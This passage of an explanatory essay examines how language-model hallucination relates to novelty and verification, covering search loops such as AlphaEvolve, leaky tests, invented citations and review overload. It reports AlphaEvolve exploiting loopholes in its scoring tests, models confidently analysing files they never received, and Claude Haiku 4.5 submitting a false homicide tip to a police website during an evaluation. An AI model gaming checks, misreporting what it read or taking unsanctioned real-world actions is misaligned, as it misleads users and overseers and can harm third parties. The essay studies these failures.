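| Chain of verification | The model drafts an answer, checks it by asking itself questions, and revises it | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen, −3% to +2% for Mistral | +5% to +8% for the Llama models, about +2% for Mistral |
| DoLa | The program favours tokens that become more probable between the model's earlier and later layers | Mostly between −2.5% and −0.5% | About −8% for Llama 1B, −3% to −2% for Llama 8B and Mistral |
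| Retrieval | The program adds documents from a database to the prompt | Between −5% and +3%, with no clear pattern | Not tested |

Whether reducing errors also reduces novelty therefore seems to depend on the method. Chain of verification may increase novelty because its questions make a model reconsider its first idea, though Banerjee and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Retrieval might have had more effect with better documents, since the programming problems were written as little stories and the tutorials and technical documentation in the database often didn't match them.

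The study measured creativity but not hallucination, which is an important gap. We can't tell how much accuracy each method gained on these tasks, so we can't compare that gain with the novelty lost or added. The programming novelty score also counts unusual techniques in programs that don't work. But the share of programs that passed their tests and obeyed the restrictions hardly changed, so the extra variety from chain of verification doesn't seem to have come with many more failures.

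Banerjee and colleagues then tried to reverse DoLa's effect. They amplified the five layers whose activity best predicted novel programs and suppressed the five that predicted them worst. Novelty rose in Llama and Qwen without a loss of correctness, whereas Glazer and colleagues had found a trade-off in models of about the same size. The results may differ because Banerjee and colleagues judged novelty and correctness on the same programs, while Glazer and colleagues tested creativity on stories and accuracy on unrelated questions.

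### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would apply the same kind of steering to much larger models and score every response for both novelty and support. Researchers could steer a model at several strengths, draw 100 responses to each prompt at each strength, and count the different valid answers.

| Hypothetical result | Valid responses out of 100 | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|
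| No steering | 90 | 10 |
| Steering, if errors buy novelty | 60 | 40 |
| Steering, if errors buy nothing | 60 | 10 |

A surprise score could rise by the same amount in both steered cases, because invalid responses can be surprising too. Counting distinct valid answers would distinguish the two cases. It would also help show whether the extra errors are worth accepting, since someone who can test answers easily and reliably might gladly accept 30 more failures for 30 more ideas.

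The prompts would need many possible answers and an independent way to check them, such as programs with hidden tests or stories with fact sheets. One group of raters could judge novelty and another support, so that neither score influenced the other. Steering the model with the same strength in random directions would show how much harm any disturbance does. Adding random words to the prompt, as Luo and colleagues did, would show whether a model can produce as many valid ideas with fewer errors.

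The researchers should also repeat the experiment but allow the model to label any response as a guess. If the labelled guesses contained as many valid new ideas as the unlabelled responses, novelty would still require candidates that might be wrong, but a model wouldn't have to present them as true.

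## How much of the work is done by the test?

Labelling a guess as a guess doesn't show whether it is right. In some of the best-known discoveries made with language models, a program checked the guesses, often thousands of them. Experiments that replace either the model or the program suggest that both deserve substantial credit. Models propose changes that succeed much more often than random ones, but most proposals still fail, and the successes would be hard to find without a reliable test.

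### One loop from start to finish

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly editing and scoring them. The system's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Applying his method at two levels multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that needs 48.

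The loop has five steps:

1. People write a starting program and a scoring function. For the matrix problem, the program was a standard numerical optimizer, which adjusts a set of numbers until they describe a valid way to multiply.
2. AlphaEvolve builds a prompt from programs it has already tried, along with their scores, and asks a model for an improvement. A fast model makes most of the suggestions, and a stronger one makes occasional better ones.
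3. The model replies with edits, each giving a piece of the existing code and its replacement.
4. The edited program runs from several random starting points. Its score depends on the fewest multiplications it reaches and how often it reaches that number. The scoring function rounds every entry to a whole or half number, so an approximate method can't pass as an exact one.
5. The program and its score go into a database that keeps a mix of high-scoring and unusual programs, and the loop returns to step 2.

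The faster methods came from 15 successful rounds of editing. Every edit implies a prediction that it will improve the score, and usually nothing in the prompt or the training data establishes that it will. In that sense the edits are unsupported outputs, but a wrong edit wastes only the time it takes to score it.

The model writes a program that searches for a way to multiply matrices, rather than proposing one directly. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve in this way on many of their 67 mathematical problems, giving each program a fixed time to run, such as 100 seconds. One slow call to the model could then start a fast search through millions of candidates. Some of the credit therefore belongs to ordinary numerical search rather than to the model or the test.

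### From millions of samples to thousands

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, explain that they paired a model with a "systematic evaluator" because models make plausible but incorrect statements. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems:

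| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model edits | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| Model samples | Millions | Thousands are enough |
| Effect of a better model | No benefit from larger models | Better results |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |

The drop from millions of samples to thousands suggests that the proposals now contribute more to the results. But the systems tackled different problems, and AlphaEvolve can use far more computing time to test each candidate, which may explain part of the drop.

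Georgiev and colleagues made a more direct comparison by changing only the model. On a fairly simple problem about inequalities, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. The expensive model cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, so the cheap one cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate solutions. A good test can make up for a weaker proposer, but only if the proposer sometimes produces something worth keeping.

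### Model edits against random edits

Before language models, researchers who evolved programs usually changed the code at random. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared random edits with a language model's edits on a short function containing up to five bugs. Four of the bugs were wrong variable names, and the fifth was a wrong number. A single edit had to fix all the bugs. With five bugs, random edits never succeeded in 100,000 trials, while a small model trained on programmers' past changes sometimes did.

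Random editing fails because the chances multiply. If a random edit had a one in ten chance of making each one, it would make all five corrections only once in 100,000 trials. The model can make related changes together because it was trained on examples of people doing so. The test favoured the model, though, since wrong variable names are a common mistake that programmers often fix. A discovery might need a change no programmer has made before.

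*Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023) also compared a model's edits to existing software with random edits. The best prompt for the model produced over 75% more changes that passed the software's tests than one of the standard random methods did, although random edits produced more valid and more varied changes.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed the test to measure the loss of variety. They had a model edit a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit, good or bad. They then counted the different program structures, ignoring details such as whether a step turned left or right. Random edits produced about 143 structures, while the model's edits produced a median of about 10. The program often just alternated between two versions.

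The figures depended heavily on the prompt and the model. Asking for "exploratory modifications" raised the same model's average to 140 structures. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached up to 225, more than random editing, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once and used a very small programming language, so these rankings may not hold elsewhere. They also didn't check whether any of the programs were useful.

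Together, these studies show that model proposals are far from blind. They resemble the narrow searches for chemical reactions described earlier, which do well when the answer is somewhere familiar. The test can't correct this narrowness by itself, because it can only select from the candidates the model proposes.

### What the loop adds to plain sampling

The simplest way to use a model with a test, without an evolutionary loop, is repeated sampling, which *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes as drawing outputs until one passes the test or a limit is reached. When the test gives a score instead of a pass or fail, the equivalent is to draw many programs and keep the highest-scoring one.

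Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse when it gave the model the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier results. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found weaker evidence for evolution in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per problem on each method. Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A method that also showed the model some earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring the best ones, matched or beat it on six. However, they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that these simple methods did worse than evolution in the three areas it examined.

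*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the mixed results. The researchers ran each method with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a budget of 600,000 tokens per problem, counting everything the model read and wrote. The 40 problems came from programming contests and had no known perfect solutions. One example was planning a patrol route for a camera car.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
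|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, keeping the best | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, adapted to the token budget | 27 | 1,402 |
| Repeated short attempts, each revising a program using its test results | 54 | 1,560 |

Revision scored more than 130 points higher than plain sampling while testing just over half as many programs. ShinkaEvolve also used test results, but its prompts included several earlier programs, which left fewer tokens for writing new ones.

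In plain sampling, the test only determines which attempt to keep. In revision, it also provides information the model can use in its next attempt. When Xu and colleagues removed error messages and the results of individual test cases from the feedback, the model's chance of fully repairing a partly failing program in its next turn fell from 52% to 36%. The final scores didn't clearly differ, so the model could partly make up for the missing details over a longer run. Still, the search is structured if a failed attempt helps with the next one. Much of revision's advantage over plain sampling comes from this structure, which the analogy with unstructured search leaves out.

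### The people who set up the search

People do some of the work when they formulate the problem, before the loop between model and test starts. One problem that Gideoni and colleagues studied is to find the smallest possible value of a certain number in Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve had lowered the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods in their comparison matched it. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions more easily. All the methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

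Hints can matter as much as the test. For one geometric problem, Georgiev and colleagues first ran AlphaEvolve without any help and got poor constructions. When they told it how small a construction was possible, but not how to build one, it immediately did better and eventually matched the known result. They could give this hint because they already knew the answer, which nobody knows for an open problem.

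Setting up a problem took Georgiev and colleagues up to a few hours on average. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes people spending many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions. The difference may come from the kind of problem. Many mathematical questions have an obvious quantity to maximize, while in other fields people may not know exactly what they want until a program produces something they don't want.

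### More attempts don't replace a test

Coverage grows with the number of attempts. If every problem has a hit rate of 1% and the attempts are independent, coverage is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

If some problems are much easier than others, coverage can grow much more slowly once the easy ones are solved. Suppose the hit rate is 10% for half of the problems and 0.01% for the rest. Average coverage reaches about 50% after 100 attempts, when nearly all the easier problems have been solved, but only 55% after 1,000 and 82% after 10,000.

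Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the sampled answers is right, whether or not anyone can identify it. Someone who draws 300 answers at a hit rate of 1% and then picks one at random still has a 1% chance of being right, the same as if they had drawn only one.

Taking the most common answer is better only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the right answer appears 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 10% of the time, drawing more answers makes the vote more likely to be wrong. Voting would therefore fail on the consistent errors described earlier.

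### A test that lets mistakes through

Most tests make some mistakes. Suppose 1% of candidates are good and the test accepts 95% of them. The odds that a candidate is good start at 1 to 99, and a pass changes them as follows:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of good candidates accepted / share of bad candidates accepted).

If the test also accepts 5% of bad candidates, a pass multiplies the odds by 95/5 = 19. The odds become 19 to 99, so about 16% of the candidates that pass are good. If it accepts only 0.1% of bad ones, a pass multiplies the odds by 950, and about 91% are good.

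| Good candidates before the test | Good among those that pass, if 5% of bad ones pass | Good among those that pass, if 0.1% of bad ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 99% |

A tenfold better proposer can partly compensate for a leaky test, but rejecting more bad candidates has a larger effect here. Accepting more good ones hardly helps, since accepting all of them instead of 95% would raise the share of accepted candidates that are good only from 16% to 17%.

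Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem either. Someone who accepts the first candidate to pass the leaky test will stop after about 17 attempts on average, and that candidate will be good only 16% of the time. The stricter test takes about 95 attempts, so a leaky test can make a search look efficient by ending it too early.

The same formula roughly divides the credit between the model and the test. If a random generator is right once in a million attempts and a model once in a hundred, the model improves the odds about 10,000-fold, and the strict test improves them another 950-fold. Even the strict test would pass about a thousand bad candidates for every good one if they came from the random generator, and 99% of the model's proposals would be bad if nothing tested them. Both contributions are necessary, so the discovery can't be credited to just one of them.

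This division assumes that the test makes mistakes at a fixed rate, but a search that keeps using the same test will tend to find its weak points. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes, such as when the test checked only a limited number of points to see whether a function was positive everywhere. For example, cos(2πx) equals 1 at every whole number and −1 halfway between them, so a test that checks only whole numbers would wrongly pass it. A loophole that random candidates rarely hit can become the most rewarding target for a search that builds on high scores.

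Noise has a similar effect. Gideoni and colleagues also searched for good ways to combine several model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. The designs that scored best during the search lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on new questions, while a simple majority vote lost about 5. They estimate that reducing the typical error of a score to half a point would take more than 60 repetitions of the questions, which implies an error of about 2.2 points with the usual three repetitions. With an error that large, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good designs would look about 5 points better than it was by luck alone, which is roughly how much more accuracy the selected designs lost than the majority vote.

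Testing a design again before choosing it removes much of this luck, which is why Gideoni and colleagues recommend rerunning the most promising designs. The second test's errors have to differ from the first's, because if a faulty test always gives the same result for a design, passing it twice is no more evidence than passing it once.

### Where good tests exist

Mathematics has the nearest thing to a perfect test in the proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. If a model makes up a step, the checker rejects it, however convincing it looks. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (September 2026) uses AI to produce proofs in this form. The theorem supports a famous result about how much a referee can verify by questioning powerful but untrusted machines that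 share quantum entanglement. The main remaining risk with such proofs is that the formal statement differs from what the mathematicians meant.

One of Georgiev and colleagues' projects shows how the available tests can change within a single problem. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be. In the finite version, space is a grid with p points along each side, where p is prime, and lines that leave one side re-enter at the other. For a three-dimensional grid, AlphaEvolve found sets with

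p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. With p = 5, for instance, the set has 53 of the 125 points.

The first test covered many primes but couldn't show that the construction worked for all of them. A second AI system, Deep Think, then produced a proof and a formula for the size, and the researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes. A third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that the proof checker Lean could verify. In four dimensions, the new proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with the results, so mathematicians had to check the proof by hand.

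People still do the testing for some important results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, lists Lorist and Schwenninger's August 2026 solution to Crouzeix's conjecture, a well-known question about matrices. They credit GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and suggesting the lead that worked, but they developed and verified the final proof themselves.

Whether a good test exists depends more on the question than on the field. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve helped reduce errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. This is biology, but a computer can count the errors. Finding out whether a new drug works takes an experiment, and Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

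A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. In *EvoMO-SR* (Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model proposed formulas for scientific data, and a separate program fitted the numbers in them. The system fitted the data better than its competitors in seven of eight comparisons, including on data outside the range it had trained on. Yet no tested method reliably recovered the formula that had generated the data. Fit, though an excellent test of prediction, was therefore a poor test of whether the system had discovered the underlying law.

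### New concepts that nobody can check yet

Scientific ideas often have no quick test. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) conclude that generating and exploring more ideas can increase creativity, but that getting correct ones depends on strong signals for evaluating them. They also call current methods of judging ideas vague and subjective.

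Yan and colleagues tried to find out what such ideas contain by having models invent scientific concepts in three technical fields. They produced 32,400 outputs, collected 1,080 human judgments, and classified the outputs by novelty and by how far existing evidence could verify them. Among the outputs that went beyond what anyone could check, they separated "creative synthesis", which combines ideas in a potentially meaningful way, from "groundless fabrication". Creative synthesis made up 4.7%, and this class persisted when they changed the model, the field, the way of generating concepts or the numerical measure of meaning.

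If the 4.7% applies to all the outputs, it amounts to about 1,500 concepts. But it doesn't measure how many would pass an experiment or proof, because a concept can be new, coherent and wrong. If one in twenty of these concepts turned out to be right, that would be about 0.24% of all the outputs, and someone would still have to investigate about 1,500 ideas to find about 76 good ones.

Another of their experiments comes closer to a real test. They checked whether models could come up with concepts that scientists introduced after the models' training data ended. In controlled tasks that involved combining ideas, the models produced approximations of some of these concepts. This is good evidence that a model can reach a useful concept without having read about it. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have picked out those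 concepts before they were known. The controlled tasks may also have made the right combination much easier to reach than it would be in open-ended research.

### Search inside a chain of reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering can do some proposing and testing by themselves. Suppose a model is looking for a factor of 91. Because 91 is odd, the model can rule out every even number. It then tries 3, which fails and also rules out 9, and then 7, which works. This search is structured because each failure rules out several candidates at once, even if the model's first suggestion was a guess.

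Three things make this possible. The reasoning stays in the prompt, so later steps can take account of earlier failures. The model can check a partial result before building on it. It can also withdraw a step and try another, although it can't delete what it has written. A single answer drawn without reasoning has none of these.

Checking partial results can save a lot of work. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with two options, only one of which is right. Someone who guesses all ten steps and checks only the final answer needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete attempts on average. Someone who can check each step needs about two guesses per step, or 20 in total, even without remembering which option failed.

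Training can encourage a model to check its work. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that score each reasoning step as well as the final answer. A model that has learned to check its work still performs part of the test's function after training ends.

Its checks are less reliable than a proof checker's, though, because the same model makes both the proposals and the checks. If the model has learned something false, that error may both produce a wrong answer and let it pass the check. In that case, passing the check adds little evidence that the answer is right.

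### Two other meanings of "hallucination"

The code that AlphaEvolve wrote for its matrix search contains a function called "hallucinate". To encourage exploration, it replaces some of the numbers with random noise, each with a probability of up to 20%. This is random exploration, but the noise comes from a random number generator and contains no false statements. Novikov and colleagues don't isolate the function's effect, so we can't tell whether it contributed to the result.

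Protein designers also use the word "hallucination", for a method in which a program typically starts with a random sequence of amino acids, makes small random changes, and keeps those that improve the score from a neural network that predicts how proteins fold. The network guides the search by scoring candidates, so its role is closer to that of the test than to that of a language model making up an answer. Because this is guided optimization, its successes are not evidence that false statements from language models lead to discoveries.

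## What the analogy implies for working with AI

The exploration, rewarded-guessing and patterned-failure views lead to different advice for people who work with language models. Suppose a researcher asks a model for a published source to support a claim.

On the exploration view, she should ask for ten possible sources, look up each one and discard those that don't exist. On the rewarded-guessing view, she should tell the model that a made-up source is worse than none, and her university should choose models partly by how readily they decline to answer. On the patterned-failure view, she should find out how the model tends to fail on this kind of request and change the set-up, perhaps by connecting it to a database of papers so it doesn't have to recall titles.

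Some of this advice conflicts. A request for ten sources encourages the model to keep going after it has run out of real ones, much as Ivgi and colleagues' models made up extra colours for the Olympic rings. An instruction to abstain would shorten the list, but it might also remove a real paper that the model has only partly memorized. The longer list is better if she can look up a title in seconds, because the extra misses hardly matter, but if she can't look anything up, each extra title could mislead her. If the model keeps naming the same nonexistent paper, more samples won't help and a stated penalty may not either, so she will have to change the wording or the tools.

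On all three views, she should look up the source before citing it, and the model should label uncertain answers as guesses. A labeled guess is no longer a bluff, and it can still start a search. On the patterned-failure view, labels will miss some errors, because models can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

### Three conditions for a harmless trial

An unsupported output is a harmless trial if it meets three conditions:

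- The reader can see that it is a conjecture.
- Someone will test it before relying on it.
- A miss costs little.

One condition can sometimes make up for another. A reader who tests everything can manage without labels, and a bad suggestion for a story title does little harm even if it is neither labeled nor tested. But each condition has failed in recent cases.

### Invented citations

The format of a reference in a scientific paper implies that the work exists and that the author has seen it, so an invented reference is not marked as a conjecture. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many invented references have entered the literature. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research.

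A title that nobody can find isn't necessarily a hallucination. People cited obscure works and made mistakes long before language models existed, and software misreads some references. Zhao and colleagues therefore worked in stages:

1. A program extracted each title and searched for it in two large indexes, which matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A small language model removed entries that probably weren't academic works, leaving 2.33% unmatched.
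3. The program extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, leaving 1.54%.
4. The researchers looked for the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if it had a clear record there or if several papers cited it.
5. They compared the unmatched rate with the rate before ChatGPT and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. These are the estimates for August 2025:

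| Collection | Invented references as a share of all references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932, assuming the trends continued after August. The method can't identify which references are invented or prove that a model produced the excess. But the excess was larger in papers whose wording suggested AI use, and it's hard to think of another cause that fits the timing. The estimate leaves out real papers cited for claims that aren't in them, which Zhao and colleagues think are more common.

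Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references. At arXiv's rate, someone checking references at random would go through about 256 on average before finding an invented one, so occasional spot checks would rarely find any. About 78.8% of invented references got past arXiv's moderators, whose job doesn't include auditing reference lists. When Zhao and colleagues traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

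A more cautious model would only partly solve this problem. If it had written "possible source, not checked" beside each title, the author would still have deleted the note, because a bibliography has no place for one. Either the note has to stay with the title when it is copied, or someone has to check the source before the note is deleted.

### Analyses of files that never arrived

Sometimes a user attaches a contract and asks for a summary, but the upload fails, or the file is a scan with no readable text. The model may write a summary anyway, using the request, the file name and its general knowledge of contracts. The user has the file and could easily check the summary against it, but probably nobody will, because the user asked for a summary to avoid reading the contract.

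The figures people quote about this problem come from tests of a slightly different one. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay written by Claude and published by Hetzscholdt in October 2026, gives rates of 86.7% for OpenAI's o3 and 9% for GPT-5, and credits both to OpenAI. To get these figures, OpenAI removed the images from prompts, left in the questions about them, and counted how often the model answered confidently. OpenAI's tests of deceptive behaviour date from the GPT-5 system card, a safety report published with the model, and the company later ran such tests on GPT-5.4.

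The percentages come from tests in which OpenAI deliberately removed images, so they don't measure how often a model makes up a summary of a missing contract in ordinary use. The large difference between the two models does suggest that developers can greatly reduce the behaviour.

As the essay points out, an invented summary is worse than an ordinary factual error in that it also implies that the model read the file. A quick test is to ask the model for exact quotations from the beginning, middle and end, and then search for them in the document. This also detects incomplete uploads. The upload program could help by reporting, for instance, that the model received 3 of 60 pages.

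### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of several kinds of unintended action. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description.

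The tip counts as a hallucination because it was plausible, false and unsupported. But the model wrote it while filling in a form as an example, whereas a wrong birthday is a failed attempt to answer a question. The same words would have been harmless fiction in a draft, so the serious mistake was submitting them.

The police later found the tip in the site's records, labeled as spam. It had never reached investigators, so it did little harm, but only by luck. A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

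### A collaboration that worked

All three conditions held in a mathematical success from November 2026. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If the three possible cables between three towns cost 1, 2 and 3, the minimum spanning tree is the two cheaper cables. For large networks, computer scientists wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, 2026) gives such a method.

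Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the problem had been open for decades, though earlier methods came very close. The best method without random choices exceeded linear time by a slowly growing factor that stays below 5 for any network anyone could store. A method that uses random choices had already reached linear time. The new result therefore matters more to theory than to practical work such as laying cables.

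Khanna and his co-authors write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They carefully verified the ideas, then simplified and clarified them. They treated the model's output as a conjecture until they had checked it, which they had the expertise to do. If the ideas had been wrong, the researchers would have lost some time. One success doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, though, and failed attempts are much less likely to become papers.

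Simplifying and clarifying a proof is separate from testing it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, some with proofs that Lean had certified. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that hardly anyone understood any of the proofs yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on one of the problems, said its proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics. People who want to build on a certified proof still need someone to explain it. The two kinds of checking can also be combined. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on a related network problem, credits AI with help on some of the proofs and the writing, and comes with Lean files for readers to run.

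### When another guess pays

A small cost model shows how the conditions interact. It needs five quantities:

- V is the value of a hit.
- q is the hit rate.
- c is the cost of checking one candidate.
- f is the share of wrong candidates that pass the check.
- L is the loss from each error that gets through.

If the check accepts every right candidate and producing a guess costs almost nothing, one more guess is worth on average

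qV − c − (1 − q)fL.

This is positive when

q > (c + fL)/(V + fL).

With no check, c is 0 and f is 1, so a guess is worth making only if q > L/(V + L). This is the break-even rule for exams that Kalai and colleagues use, with the penalty k equal to L/V. With a perfect check, f is 0 and the rule becomes q > c/V. The harm from errors no longer matters, because no errors get through. As the check improves, the advice shifts from abstaining towards sampling.

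The following figures are made up, but they show how much the threshold can vary.

| Task | V | c | f | L | Hit rate needed with the check | Hit rate needed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short program with automated tests | $100 | $0.10 | 0.1% | $1,000 | 1.1% | 91% |
| Reference for a paper | $5 | $1 | 1% | $200 | 43% | 98% |
| New reactor design | $1 million | $50,000 | 1% | $10 million | 14% | 91% |

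A model that is wrong 98% of the time is still worth using for the program but not for the reference. Looking up a title takes little effort, but one more reference isn't worth even that. In all three cases, anyone who skips the check needs a model that is nearly always right.

The formula applies to each new guess, so the user can also use it to decide when to stop, provided that q is updated after each miss. In the earlier example, half the problems have a hit rate of 10% and half have a hit rate of 0.01%. If the user can't tell them apart in advance, each miss makes it more likely that the problem is one of the hard ones.

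| Misses so far | Chance that the next guess is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 1.1% |
| 30 | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.06% |

If the effort of a perfect check is worth 1% of the value of a hit, the user should give up on repeated sampling after 21 misses. A user who assumed the average hit rate of 5% for every sample would never give up. After stopping, the user can still try a different wording, a different model or a new piece of information, any of which may raise the hit rate.

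The value of another hit also depends on the task. It adds nothing if a question has one answer and the model has already given it. Someone who wants many ideas, such as metaphors for time, benefits from each new one but not from repeats, so asking again soon stops being worthwhile if the model compares time to a river in most of its answers.

### When checking can't keep up

The cost model treats c and f as fixed, but in practice the check often depends on people with limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main program.

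The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end of the study |
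|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was also growing. The number with a commented human review rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32%/11%).

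He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. Automated review may therefore have replaced much of the reviewing people did before. But a developer undoes a change only after noticing a problem, and He and colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. We can't tell from these data whether f, the share of errors that get through, went up.

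Replacing careful review with quick review could cost a company a good deal. Suppose a useful change is worth $500, 80% of proposed changes are good, and an error that gets through costs $5,000. A careful $50 review that misses 2% of the bad changes leaves an average gain of $330 per proposal. A quick $10 review that misses 30% leaves $90. The company would save $40 on each review, but its average gain per proposal would fall by $240, and a count of merged changes would not show the loss.

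Adding AI reviewers doesn't necessarily relieve human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling a large volume of changes. Its interviews suggest that teams may turn to AI review because they are already overloaded, so the survey result isn't evidence that the tools make the overload worse.

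He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much review happens and how thorough it is, alongside targets for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review. In the cost model, these are the changes where L is small or an automated test already keeps f low.

### Practices for working with a model

*Error penalties and stated confidence.* For answers that nobody will check, a user can put L/V in the prompt as the penalty for an error, as in Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics. Models still tend to answer too often under such a penalty, so it also helps to ask for their confidence and keep a record of it. If only 70 of 100 answers given with "90% confidence" are right, the user should read 90% as 70% for questions of that kind. Stated confidence is most useful for deciding what to check first. Some errors come with very high confidence,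 so it is a poor reason to skip a check when an error would be serious.

The analogy suggests separating conjectures from assertions. A user can first ask for conjectures and what would show each one to be wrong, then move a statement into the final document only after it passes a check. For citations, the user can settle the claim first and then search for a source, instead of asking the model to recall one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models, offers some support. None of the 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for citations contained a formal one, so all the invented citations came from prompts that did ask for citations.

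The audit concludes that citation hallucination is "induced, not intrinsic". That goes too far if it suggests that the underlying problem disappears. A model that gives no references can still get the facts wrong, and the reader then has fewer details to look up. It is safer to get references from a search tool.

*Checking against independent sources.* In the same audit, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% for citations that three or more models agreed on. In the made-up example of a reference for a paper, a citation isn't worth looking up at 16.5%, while at 95.6% it is well worth looking up but not safe to use unchecked. Agreement probably works well for citations because there are many ways to invent a title and only one way to get a real one right. But it favours famous papers, which many models know, and may filter out the obscure one a researcher needs. It also fails when models share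 a mistake, as they do with some invented package names.

A simpler filter used only the text of the reference. It ranked real and invented citations in the right order about 83% of the time when the citations came from models it hadn't been trained on, mainly because invented ones tend to list fewer authors. The filter could help an editor choose which citations to look up first, but it isn't reliable enough to justify accepting one.

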